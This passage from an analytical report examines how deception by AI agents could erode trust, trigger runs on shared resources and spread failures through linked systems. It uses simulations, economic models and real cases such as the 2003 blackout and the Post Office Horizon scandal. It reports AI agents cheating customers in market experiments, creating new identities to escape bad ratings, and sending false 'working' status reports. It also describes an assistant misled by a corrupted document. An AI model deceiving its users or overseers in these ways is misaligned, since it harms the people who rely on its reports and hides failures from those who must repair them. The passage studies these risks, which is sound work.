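Small, temporary groups of deceivers were enough to shift the population towards agents that always betray. The Conversation's article about the study, *We made deceptive robots to see why fake news spreads*, puts the share of deceivers at less than 1%. Even one deceiver in a population of 50 is 2%, so this figure must be an average, and a typical generation must have had no deceivers.

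Most of the agents that benefited were not deceivers. Agents that always betrayed but never deceived gained from the confusion without giving anything up, so they outcompeted the deceivers that had caused it. In the version with rewritten memories, these agents stayed dominant for many generations after the deceivers had gone. Cooperative agents then recovered, until deceivers reappeared and the cycle restarted.

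Cooperation collapsed permanently only when deceiving did not reduce the deceivers' payoff. The collapse took about 2,600 generations when deceivers spread confusion by randomizing memories, and just over 500 when they created false beliefs by rewriting them. Deceivers who spread confusion could not sustain themselves if deceiving reduced their payoff by more than about 0.2, or 7% of the reward for mutual cooperation. Those who created false beliefs could tolerate a reduction of up to about 0.9, or 30% of the reward. AI agents can produce a false report with almost no effort, so what they lose by lying is mainly whatever penalty follows discovery. If nobody discovers the lies, they come close to the conditions under which cooperation collapsed.

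Cooperation is fragile in the simulation because agents remember moves but not who made them. An agent that follows "tit for tat", copying the last move it saw, may punish its next partner for something an earlier one did, or for a betrayal that never happened. Real organisations usually know whom they are dealing with. If the hospital's supplier can trace a false report to one purchasing agent, it can keep cooperating with the others. Kopp and colleagues' figure of less than 1% therefore applies to agents that have faulty memories and cannot tell their partners apart, and seems a poor guide to how many deceptive agents a hospital network could withstand.

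### Honest agents that do not check

In these simulations, people and machines behave alike. Sarkadi (2024) extended the public goods approach to self-governing societies in which people and machines adapt to each other, though their ability to adapt is limited, and asked how well these societies could withstand large-scale deception. Later research in this line examined what happens when some AI agents never change their behaviour.

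In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) simulated 900 agents that could deceive, tell the truth without checking others, or tell the truth and investigate. With their usual settings, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller but loses 0.15 to an investigator. A truth-teller gains 0.25 relative to an investigator, because both are honest but checking lowers the investigator's payoff. No strategy can win for long because investigators drive out deceivers, truth-tellers then do better than investigators, and deceivers return to exploit the truth-tellers.

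The researchers then made some agents permanent truth-tellers, as a developer might by releasing reliably honest AI agents. This increased deception among the others. On a grid where each agent dealt with four neighbours, deception peaked when 13% of agents were permanent truth-tellers, with about 85% of the remaining agents deceiving. Permanent truth-tellers stay honest however much they lose, so deceivers always have someone to exploit.

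Permanent investigators had the opposite effect. When they made up 29% of the agents on the grid, about 66% of the others told the truth. When every agent dealt with every other, 80% told the truth with investigators at 20%. Adding more investigators did not improve these results. In networks where a few agents have most of the connections, truth-telling reached about 74% with investigators at only 1%, though permanent truth-tellers could do similar harm at 2%.

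These results seem to conflict with broader research. Han and colleagues cite models in which a small share of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation, and an experiment in which such agents kept more self-interested people cooperating. The conflict may come from the payoffs, because Song and colleagues measure success by relative advantage, so one agent's gain is always another's loss. They cite earlier findings that deception becomes stable when agents care about doing better than others, but not when they care only about their own payoff. Suppliers competing for one hospital contract may resemble the first case, while hospitals sharing saline in a shortage may resemble the second.

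Song and colleagues also summarise earlier work on how cooperation can recover. It found that agents need to allow for possible deception when deciding how far to trust strangers, and that this takes considerable mental effort. That effort is hard for a nurse at the end of a shift. A software agent does not tire, but it may still accept a claim because it looks official.

### Reputation, contracts and repeated dealings

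Real societies have protections that these simulations mostly omit. Buyers keep records of who cheated them, contracts impose penalties for false statements, and suppliers want their customers to come back. These protections can make honesty more profitable than lying even when a buyer can't judge a particular report, but they work only if somebody discovers enough of the lies.

Reputation protects customers if a supplier cannot easily change its name. Sarkadi and colleagues give the example of Silk Road, an illegal online drugs market that flourished even though customers had little prospect of taking a dishonest seller to court. Users checked sellers' records in public forums and earned rewards for exposing bad sellers. AI agents could weaken this protection by easily creating new identities, as the agent in the British test did.

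In the simulated car market of *Agent Bazaar*, however, the problem was mainly that buyers did not consistently use the information they had. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while deceptive sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. With an added safeguard that made them more sceptical, buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

Ratings work there because buyers see a car's true quality after they pay. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates an online shop where buyers also discover quality after paying, and where sellers can back their claims with guarantees. With some services, buyers don't find out even then. A customer may never learn whether a repair was necessary, and a hospital that receives a plausible safety assessment may never learn whether the agent carried out the tests. A good rating for such a service reflects how convincing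 the supplier is.

A contract can replace trust by penalising deception. In the stock-report example, a deceptive supplier saves £60 by not counting. If the hospital discovers one false report in five, a penalty above £300 makes lying unprofitable on average. If it discovers only 2.7%, as people given a general warning did in the tests with hijacked agents, the penalty has to exceed £2,200. An AI agent has no money to pay the penalty unless its owner provides some, so a contract protects the hospital only if the hospital can identify the company behind the agent.

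Repeated dealings can keep a supplier honest without a formal penalty. A trusted supplier that charges £100 earns £40 on each honest report and £100 on a false one, so a lie earns it an extra £60. If the hospital always finds out and takes its business elsewhere, honesty is more profitable as long as the supplier expects at least two more orders. If the hospital discovers one lie in five, the supplier must expect at least eight. This incentive would disappear if agents chose a new supplier for every order, or if suppliers could return under another name.

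*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested one-off and repeated dealings between agents built on GPT-5.1, some of which acted as experts who knew better than their customers what the customers needed. In one-off dealings, the market largely broke down, and the agents did worse than people had in similar experiments. But poor pricing explains much of the breakdown, because the experts regularly set prices at which customers would lose on average. When the agents dealt with one another over several rounds, prices fell and customers returned.

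The experts kept cheating after the customers returned, and the customers tolerated it because they seemed to judge offers mostly by price. A few experts also ended up with most of the business. Among people, repeated dealings protect buyers because a cheated customer usually goes elsewhere. These agents kept buying, so trade recovered while the deception continued. This outcome is closer to the hidden route than to withdrawal, and an observer who measured only the amount of trade would mistake it for a success.

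Buyers could also pay for verification. In the original example, where each honest supplier has costs of £60, a verified report would be worth the full £100. If a check costs £30, as the recount in the imaginary hospital does, an honest supplier can pay for it and still earn £10. Once more than 30% of unverified reports are deceptive, an honest supplier would earn less than £10 without the check. Honest suppliers would therefore start verifying their reports before the deceptive share reaches 40%, when they would otherwise leave. The market keeps its honest suppliers as long as a check costs less than £40 and the checker is honest.

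## How lost trust turns into mass withdrawal

In the markets and simulations described so far, honest participants left gradually as honesty stopped benefiting them. Step 4 of the claim can also happen suddenly, when people leave because others are leaving. Someone who joins such a rush may still trust the system and may not believe the rumour that started it.

### When people wait for others to move

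In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices between two actions whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was riots, but he also applied the idea to strikes, migration and leaving a boring lecture.

In his example, 100 people stand in a square. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join after seeing only one rioter. The riot would involve one person instead of 100, even though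 the two crowds are almost identical.

The same arithmetic applies to 100 hospitals deciding whether to switch off their purchasing agents. A hospital's threshold depends partly on how much it trusts its agent and partly on whether it has staff who can count stock by hand. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, every hospital switches off, although the average hospital would have waited for about 50 others. If one hospital has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 have a threshold of 2, only one switches off, even though the average threshold is only about 2.

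Average trust is therefore a poor predictor of collapse. The second group can also still collapse. If another hospital switches off its agent for an unrelated reason, such as an expired contract, the remaining 98 will switch theirs off too.

Granovetter's general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. The process stops when r no longer changes. He applied the rule to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it rose to about 12.2, the number who acted rose slowly to about six. Just above 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. If the hospitals' thresholds followed this curve, about four would switch off at a standard deviation of 12 and nearly all of them at 13. A survey would have to measure the standard deviation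 very precisely to distinguish these cases.

Chance also affects whether withdrawal spreads. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 gathering at random in a large city whose residents' thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 99%. Just over half of these crowds would produce no rioters or only one, because they happened to lack someone with a threshold of 0% or 1%. So if few hospitals leave after one scandal about deceptive agents, that is only weak evidence about what would happen after the next.

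People may also pay more attention to some neighbours than to others. In another of Granovetter's examples, 48 people out of 100 have joined a riot, and an onlooker will join once half the crowd has. She has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting. If she gives friends twice the weight of strangers, she acts as if 52.5% had joined, so she joins. But when Granovetter added friendships to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter, because the chain was easy to break. A hospital that watches only a few partners might likewise leave earlier or later than one that watches the whole sector.

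### Why people leave a sound bank

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given, but economists have explained why a bank's customers might have them. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, modelled a bank that lets customers withdraw at any time but lends their money for long periods. The bank can fail even though it makes no bad loans.

Suppose 100 people each deposit £100 in a bank, which lends out the whole £10,000. Each pound lent returns £1.50 if the bank waits, but only £1 if it calls in the loan early. The bank promises £110 to anyone who withdraws early. Twenty people need their money early, so the bank calls in £2,200 of loans to pay them. The remaining £7,800 grows to £11,700, and each of the 80 people who waited receives about £146.

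Suppose a patient depositor, one who doesn't need her money yet, expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank can pay £110 to only 90 people before it has almost nothing left, so if she waits, she gets nothing. It is rational for her to join the queue, even though every loan was good. Waiting is the better choice until 73 people withdraw, which is each patient depositor's threshold. But a depositor who waits to see 73 others withdraw may be too far back in the queue, so people act on what they expect others to do.

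*Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes a similar result by the economist Thomas Schelling, who included bank runs among the applications of his model. He found that the same preferences can lead to more than one stable outcome. Here, depositors with the same preferences can end up with either an orderly bank or a run.

Diamond and Dybvig point out that almost anything could set off a run, such as a bad earnings report or a run on another bank. A false report by an AI agent could do it too. A depositor may know that the report is false and still withdraw because she expects others to believe it. Exposing the falsehood helps only if it also changes what depositors expect each other to do. Whatever the trigger, the run would do real damage, because a bank that calls in loans early forces its borrowers to abandon productive investments.

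### Which AI services could face a run

Diamond and Dybvig suggest that any firm can face a crisis like a bank run if its creditors can demand their money faster than it can sell its assets. In their model, the bank serves customers in order of arrival and those who withdraw leave less for those who stay, but many AI services do not work this way.

A hospital that switches off its purchasing agent takes nothing from other hospitals. A neighbouring hospital might do the same, but only because it suspects that the first has learned something. This kind of withdrawal can still spread, but each hospital can check for itself by counting its own stock, and it loses little by taking a day to do so.

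The supplier's emergency reserve is much more like a bank. Suppose ten hospitals each have the right to claim 100 bags of saline at a day's notice, and the supplier holds only 400 because it has never had more than two claims at once. This works while the hospitals trust one another's stock reports. If they learn that some reports are false, each has a reason to claim its 100 bags before the others do. The first four claims empty the reserve, leaving nothing for the other six hospitals. Even a hospital with full shelves may claim its bags, for fear that the reserve will be empty later.

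Services that depend on shared information fall in between. A database of hospitals' spare stock becomes less useful each time a member leaves, so one departure can lead to another. But members gain nothing by leaving first, and they can wait to see whether others stay. An AI vendor that has taken large prepayments is more exposed. If its customers doubt that it will survive and can demand refunds, the earliest requests may use up its cash.

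A shortage of alternatives can also make hospitals rush to switch off their agents. If only a few temporary workers are available to count stock, the first hospitals to do so will hire them. Switching off then becomes less attractive for the other hospitals, so the rush may stop partway and leave them dependent on agents they no longer trust.

A run therefore requires more than distrust. Before predicting one, an analyst should ask what a customer would lose by leaving a day later than everyone else. A chatbot user would usually lose nothing, but a hospital with a claim on a shared reserve of saline could lose its share.

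### When one controversy triggers another

News coverage can also spread distrust. A scandal about one system may lead journalists, regulators and users to look for problems in others. If each incident triggers n others on average, the first incident leads to n more, those lead to n², and so on. When n is below 1, the expected total is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

The total is 2 when n is 0.5, and 10 when n is 0.9. At n = 1 there is no limit.

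Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, combined this kind of self-triggering with a model of public trust in AI systems that governments use to make decisions. In their model, trust and controversy change in steps. For one person, the next level of trust is

a × (average trust among the people they listen to) + (1 − a) × (their own initial trust) − b × (the controversy they perceive)

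Here a measures how easily others influence the person, and b measures how strongly the person reacts to controversy. Suppose someone with an initial trust of 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, listens to people whose average trust is 1.0. If a is 0.6, the two values combine to give a trust of 1.2. If b is 0.05, a controversy of intensity 0.5 lowers that to 1.175.

The controversy that people perceive is a constant background level, μ, plus a memory of earlier events. The next value of that memory is

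γ × (the old memory) + β × (current controversy) + α × (current trust)

A larger γ makes memories last longer, and a larger β makes controversies trigger more controversy. If α is zero, one unit of controversy adds β in the next step, then βγ, then βγ², and so on. These add up to β / (1 − γ), which is the n of the simpler calculation. With γ at 0.5, the totals are:

| β | Further controversy triggered directly by each unit (n) | Expected total |
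|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.495 | 0.99 | 100 |

Lai and colleagues used a β of 0.40 in their basic simulation. Raising it to 0.45 would double the expected total, so a society could quickly become more vulnerable as it approached the limit.

The full model is stable when the spectral radius, ρ, of the matrix combining the two equations is below 1. Trust and controversy then return to their usual levels after a shock. In simulations with γ at 0.5, the model became unstable when β reached about 0.50, almost exactly where n reaches 1. If the model is stable, even a huge scandal eventually fades, but recovery takes roughly 1 / (1 − ρ) steps, which is 10 steps when ρ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A scandal can make the model unstable only by changing how people or the media react, for instance by making each story prompt more new ones than before.

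People's initial trust does not affect ρ, so a trusting public can be closer to instability than a sceptical one. Average attitudes are also a poor guide in Granovetter's model, where the outcome depends on the spread of thresholds. Here, the outcome depends mainly on how strongly controversies trigger one another and how long people remember them.

The structure of the social network made little difference to stability in these simulations. Lai and colleagues compared a random network, two groups that mostly listened to their own members, and a network centred on one influential person. The two groups ended up with different levels of trust, but all three networks became unstable at nearly the same β. This result holds only when memory and self-triggering are strong enough compared with social influence.

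The model gives limited support to the exposed route because it leaves out the most dangerous feedback. Lai and colleagues assume that higher trust leads to more controversy, because trusted systems attract more attention. When trust falls, controversy therefore falls slightly too, which helps the system settle. In a variation, they also let the background level of controversy rise with trust, to represent wider use of AI, and the system became slightly more stable. This is plausible, since an agent that people have stopped using has fewer chances to cause a scandal.

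The exposed route would be more dangerous if low trust caused more controversy, for example by making people reinterpret ordinary errors as lies. Reversing the sign of α represents this. In a one-person version with the paper's basic values and an a of 0.65, the feedback would make the system unstable only if it were more than 200 times as strong as in the basic simulation. Lai and colleagues did not fit their values to data, so it is not yet known whether that is unrealistic. The people in the model can lose trust but never leave, so the model describes only pressure towards withdrawal.

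### Two real shocks and a survey

Finance has the clearest examples of how quickly people can react to bad news. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in 24 hours, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). Most of the bank's deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to hurry.

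However, the bank was not sound. The Federal Reserve (2023) found that the bank's board and managers had failed to manage their risks, and that the Federal Reserve's own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable it was. Depositors were reacting to real problems, not to deception by AI agents. The case is therefore good evidence that mass withdrawal can happen within a day, but it does little to establish that a lie alone can cause it. The Federal Reserve's review covers events only up to 8 March, before the worst of the run, so we cannot use it to tell how much depositors' fear that others would withdraw added to their fear of losses.

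In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The report caused US share prices to fall by about 1% within minutes. They recovered almost as quickly once the AP and the White House denied it.

Traders sold because they believed the false report, so the fall itself is an example of the hidden route. Exposing the lie ended the damage. Reporters at the White House could check the claim immediately, and traders who knew it was false could profit by buying cheap shares, which pushed prices back up. A bank run has no built-in correction like this, because a bank that has paid out half its deposits does not become more attractive to new depositors.

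The third case is a 2025 British study by the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper, which measured whether people said they would move their money, not actual withdrawals. ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) describes how the two companies used AI to create false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe. According to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, they polled 500 UK residents. After seeing such material, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely.

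The researchers projected that 1,000 advertisements could lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. They multiplied this by the average account balance of £8,267 to reach a total of about £3.3 million. The projection therefore treats a stated intention as a decision to empty an account. If only one in 20 of those who said they were likely to move their money did so, showing the advertisements to 1,000 people would produce about 30 withdrawals, worth £250,000. In the tests with hijacked agents, what people said about their own caution did not predict their behaviour well, and what they say they will do with their money may be no more reliable.

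At the time, British deposit insurance covered up to £85,000 per person at each bank, so someone with an average balance had little reason to join a run. Some respondents may not have known about or trusted the insurance. Others may have thought moving money was an easy precaution, or simply given the answer that seemed prudent. The poll figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

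The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the UK study as a hazard rather than an incident because no bank run occurred. Tech Monitor reports that the study cited First Republic Bank's 2023 collapse as an example of how networks of automated accounts can speed up a bank's failure. But such accounts could have been active without causing many withdrawals. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare depositors who saw the posts with similar depositors who did not.

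### Would insurance work for AI services?

In finance, deposit insurance removes the reason to hurry, because a depositor who is certain of being paid gains nothing by withdrawing first. Diamond and Dybvig show that in the simplest case the guarantee costs nothing, because if everyone believes it, nobody runs and the government never has to pay. A government can make such a promise credible because it can raise taxes, while a private insurer has to hold reserves. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank runs aren't madness*, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2009 that insurance had largely made runs by ordinary depositors obsolete. Silicon Valley Bank's customers ran partly because so much of their money was uninsured. Two days after the bank closed, the US government guaranteed all its deposits.

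An insurer could promise a hospital £1,000 for every shortage that a false stock report causes. This would cover the hospital's costs, but its patients would still need saline. To stop a run on the emergency reserve, hospitals would need a guarantee of the saline itself. The supplier could hold 1,000 bags instead of 400, or the government could keep the other 600. Each hospital could then be sure of its 100 bags and would have no reason to claim them early.

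Diamond and Dybvig expected that insurance might lead banks to take more risks and that regulation would probably have to accompany it. An AI vendor with insured customers would likewise have less reason to prevent false reports. Diamond and Dybvig also assumed that the bank was sound, but customers of an AI agent may not know whether it is honest. Insurance that persuades them to stay with an honest agent would also keep them with a deceptive one.

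### Pauses and corrections

Banks can also prevent a run by limiting withdrawals. In the earlier example, suppose the bank announces that it will pay only the first 50 people who withdraw early. Even if 50 people do, the bank keeps £4,500 in loans, which grow to £6,750, or £135 for each person who waits. This is more than the £110 for withdrawing early, so a depositor who can wait has no reason to rush. Any limit from 20 to 72 would work. But if the bank cannot predict how many people need cash, it may turn away someone who does.

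Stock exchanges use a similar pause. US rules stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% in a day. The drop after the false AP post was far too small to trigger this halt, so the recovery owed more to the quick denial. A halt is most useful when panic spreads faster than people can check a claim, because it gives them time to check.

The supplier could apply the same idea by delaying unusually large claims on its reserve for an hour while its staff phone the hospitals. This would remove much of the advantage of claiming first, although a hospital with an urgent need would have to wait or ask for an exception. However, stopping customers from switching off their agents would be a mistake. A bank that limits withdrawals protects sound loans, but a hospital forced to keep a deceptive agent would go on receiving false reports.

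Public corrections work best when people can check them and trust whoever makes them. In 2013, the false post came from the AP's own account, so the White House's denial was especially useful. A bank has a harder task, because it must convince depositors both that it is sound and that other depositors will stay. *Bank Run, Interrupted* describes a way to test such messages. It uses a language model to simulate a representative group of depositors, shows them a viral panic post and varies the bank's response. It then feeds the estimated chances of withdrawal into a model of how a run spreads. It checks the simulated answers against human benchmarks, but the simulated depositors have no money to lose.

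An AI vendor accused of deception gains little by saying that its agents are honest, since a dishonest vendor would say the same. An independent auditor could compare the agents' reports with their logs, but this might take weeks, whereas depositors withdrew much of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits in a day. The audits would therefore have to be routine, so that recent results were available when a rumour began. For the emergency reserve, a daily count by someone all ten hospitals trusted would be quicker and more convincing than any statement about AI. But if the count showed only 400 bags, publishing it could start a run on the reserve.

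## How failure passes between linked services and institutions

Step 5 of the claim requires services to fail faster than people can repair them. It concerns, for example, what happens to a hospital's supplier, neighbouring hospitals and everyone who depends on them after the hospital switches off its purchasing agent or keeps believing the agent's false reports. Network researchers have modelled such chains of failure mathematically, often using power grids as their example. There are also detailed records of two disasters in which people relied on false information from machines, although neither involved an AI agent.

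### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each computer needs electricity from one station, and each station needs one computer. Stations also have random links to other stations, and computers to other computers. A node, meaning a station or a computer, stops working if either of these things happens:

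- its partner in the other network stops working
- it loses its connection to the main cluster, the one large group of linked nodes in its own network.

Suppose a storm destroys some stations. The computers that depend on them stop, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers stop too, and so do the stations that need them, which cuts off more stations. Because the stations and the computers form two networks with different links, each round of losses can cut off stations or computers that were still connected after the previous round.

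If each node has four links on average, a single network keeps a main cluster until only 25% (1/4) of its nodes remain. Two fully dependent networks lose theirs when about 61% (2.4554/4) remain. Their collapse is abrupt. Just above 61%, about 31% (1.2564/4) of the nodes in each network still work, and just below it almost none do.

The equations also show that a cascade can seem to be ending when it is not. If 60% of the stations survive the storm, the share still working falls to 53% after one round, then to 43%, 39%, 36%, 34% and 33%. For the next few rounds it falls by only about 1.5 percentage points each time, and an engineer might reasonably think the worst was over. The losses then speed up, and after about 15 rounds nothing works. If 65% had survived the storm, the cascade would have stopped with 46% still working.

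Buldyrev and colleagues write that the failure of a small fraction of nodes can bring down two linked networks, but this is true only when the networks have few links to spare. With 2.5 links per node, losing 2% of the nodes is enough. With four links per node, it takes a loss of 39%, and with ten, about 75%.

Highly connected nodes, or hubs, also make paired networks more fragile. They protect a single network because random failures seldom hit a hub. In a pair, a hub may depend on a partner with few links, so it can fail whenever that partner does. For example, a large medical supplier may take all its orders through one small software firm.

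In the model, the reason a node stops makes no difference. Hospitals that disconnect from a shared system out of distrust reduce it as much as hospitals that lose power. Exposed deception could therefore lead to collapse, but with four links per node, distrust would have to remove nearly two-fifths of the network first.

### How much dependence it takes

Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, allowed some nodes to manage without a partner. Suppose every computer still needs a station, but staff can run some of the stations by hand. With four links per node, the formulas give these results:

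| Stations that need a computer | Stations that must survive to keep the computer network together | Type of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 40% | Gradual |
| 21% | About 46% | On the border between gradual and abrupt |
| All | About 61% | Abrupt |

"Gradual" here means that slightly more damage at the start causes slightly more loss at the end. The collapse may still be fast, and failures still pass back and forth between the networks. But a gradual system gives some warning, because bad storms do more harm than mild ones before any storm destroys the whole system.

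The 21% threshold applies to networks with random links. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examines two networks laid out as square grids, with links only between neighbouring nodes, and finds that any dependence between them makes collapse abrupt. A single grid holds together until fewer than 59% of its nodes remain, but two fully dependent grids collapse once fewer than 83% remain. Power lines and saline deliveries follow geography more than software does, so 21% is not necessarily a safe level of dependence for hospitals.

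Some engineers think these models leave out too much. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) argue that real power grids fail by different mechanisms and that links between networks allow new kinds of control during a cascade. In a 2014 preprint of the same research, a simulated power grid was much more vulnerable than a simple contagion model. Simple models can therefore underestimate the vulnerability of a single network and overestimate the danger of linking two. In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of such models, the effect of adding links depends on whether a power station can survive the loss of its control unit.

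Linked systems can also share a burden. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) modelled two networks that could pass excess load to each other. Adding some connections cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the other could absorb the extra load. Too many connections raised the chance again. Similarly, lending saline helps hospitals through a bad week, until they all hold so little that a shortage at one uses up its neighbours' stock.

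### What a false status report adds

The basic network models leave out repair and the need to find out what has failed. In real cascades, failures spread while people try to find and repair them, so a false report delays repair and gives the failures more time to spread.

Suppose each failed service brings down another every five days on average until someone repairs it. If staff notice at once and repairs take three days, each failure causes 0.6 more. By the formula used earlier for controversies, 1 / (1 − n), one initial failure then leads to 2.5 failures in total, counting the first. Now suppose a false report of "working" hides each failure for a day, while failures spread at the same rate and repairs take just as long. Each failure then causes 0.8 more, and the total doubles to 5. If the false report hides each failure for two days, each causes one more, and the expected total has no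 limit.

A false report that goes uncorrected for two days does the same harm whether it was an honest mistake or a deliberate deception. But an agent rewarded for keeping a service running has the most reason to send a false report when the service is down, which is when someone needs to know.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, gives an invented example of how this could happen in a power grid. An attacker corrupts a document that an AI assistant reads. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and an operator short of time accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong or outdated information, which delays containment and complicates recovery. The deception comes from an outsider, as in the tests with hijacked agents.

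### One fault in many places

Failures can pass from one service to another, but services that share a model can also fail together because of a flaw in that model. Thapa and colleagues warn of these common-mode failures, as does *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026).

Suppose 30 hospitals use purchasing agents built on one model, and a fault in that model leaves all 30 without saline on the same Monday. Ten other hospitals use agents built on other models and have ordinary orders due that week. The supplier can fill 25 orders. The 30 hospitals place emergency orders first, so 25 of them get saline. The other five go without, and so do the ten hospitals that never used the faulty model.

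The 30 empty storerooms are a common-mode failure, and the shortage at the other ten is a cascade through the supplier. If the supplier had set aside ten orders for its regular customers, it would have stopped the cascade but left 15 of the first 30 hospitals without supplies. If only 15 hospitals had used the faulty model, the supplier could have filled their emergency orders and the ten ordinary ones.

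*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes the same problem in finance mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. Banks usually rely on diversification, meaning that when one institution makes a mistake, the others can absorb the loss. If 40 agents each fail on 1% of nights for separate reasons, it is very unlikely that even five will fail together. If they share a model that fails on 1% of nights, all 40 fail together three or four times a year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and adding more agents that use the same model does not reduce the risk of them failing together.

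Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that influence one another. A compromised agent may spread harm through a technical connection or by persuading other agents to act. If persuasion alone can keep the harm spreading, cutting the technical connections will not contain it. For example, a hospital might block an agent's access to the ordering system but still receive the agent's false stock figures in a message. The paper's numerical values are only illustrative, so it does not estimate how large these risks are.

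### Silent alarms in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada lost 18.9 million working hours.

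The trouble that led to the 2003 blackout began at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, when the alarm system in its control room stopped working. The operators did not begin to suspect this for more than 90 minutes, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the organisation responsible for the grid's reliability.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's operators stop receiving new alarms |
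| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines fails |
| After 15:44 | The operators begin to suspect the alarm system |
| 16:05:57 | Another major line fails as the fast part of the cascade begins |
| 16:10:46 to 16:12 | Parts of the grid separate into islands |

The operators lost their alarms 51 minutes before the first of the three lines touched trees and failed, and they did not know the lines were out. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reported that investigators concluded the operators therefore "took no action" that might have contained the outage. The newspaper's later article, *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, reported that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area. Once the fast part of the cascade began, the grid broke apart in about six minutes, so people had to act earlier,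 while everything still looked normal.

The blackout is good evidence for part of the hidden route. The operators took the alarm system's silence as a sign that the lines were working, and this false belief gave a local problem time to grow. But the silence was not deception in the sense used here, because the alarm system gained nothing from it. Loss of trust also played no part.

The failed alarms were also only one of several causes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reports that investigators found operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which helps keep the voltage steady. If the trees had been shorter, the failed alarms might have caused no harm. Similarly, one agent's false report may be harmless until a second problem arises that the report should have revealed.

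### False accounts in the Post Office

In the British case, people believed a faulty accounting system for years. Errors in Horizon, which the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, made money appear to be missing from local branches, and the Post Office accused the subpostmasters running them of theft or false accounting. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, summarises the findings of the public inquiry's first volume. Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015 because of the faulty software. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal, and about 10,000 people are eligible for compensation. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 236 people were imprisoned.

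Horizon's false shortfalls were errors rather than deception, because they served no purpose, but the Post Office's conduct was closer to deception. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". People can therefore turn a machine's error into deception by vouching for the machine's output after they have reason to doubt it.

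Hundreds of branches also used the same faulty Horizon system, but each shortfall could look like theft by one dishonest subpostmaster. The Post Office could have compared the rate of apparent theft before and after it installed Horizon. A sharp rise across unconnected branches would have pointed to the software. Similarly, a hospital that sees only its own AI purchasing agent's errors could blame its staff for a fault it shares with 29 other hospitals.

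Horizon's false records had consequences beyond the Post Office because courts relied on them to convict people. The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions* (2026). If those cases also depended on Horizon, its errors misled a second prosecuting body.

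However, the courts and the Post Office kept operating throughout. Horizon shows that a hidden falsehood can last for years and ruin many lives without disabling the institutions that believe it. It is weaker evidence for step 5 than the blackout is. It is better evidence of why hidden falsehoods last, since the people who suffered most had little power to correct the record, and the organisation that could have corrected it kept defending it.

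### Manual fallback and independent measurement

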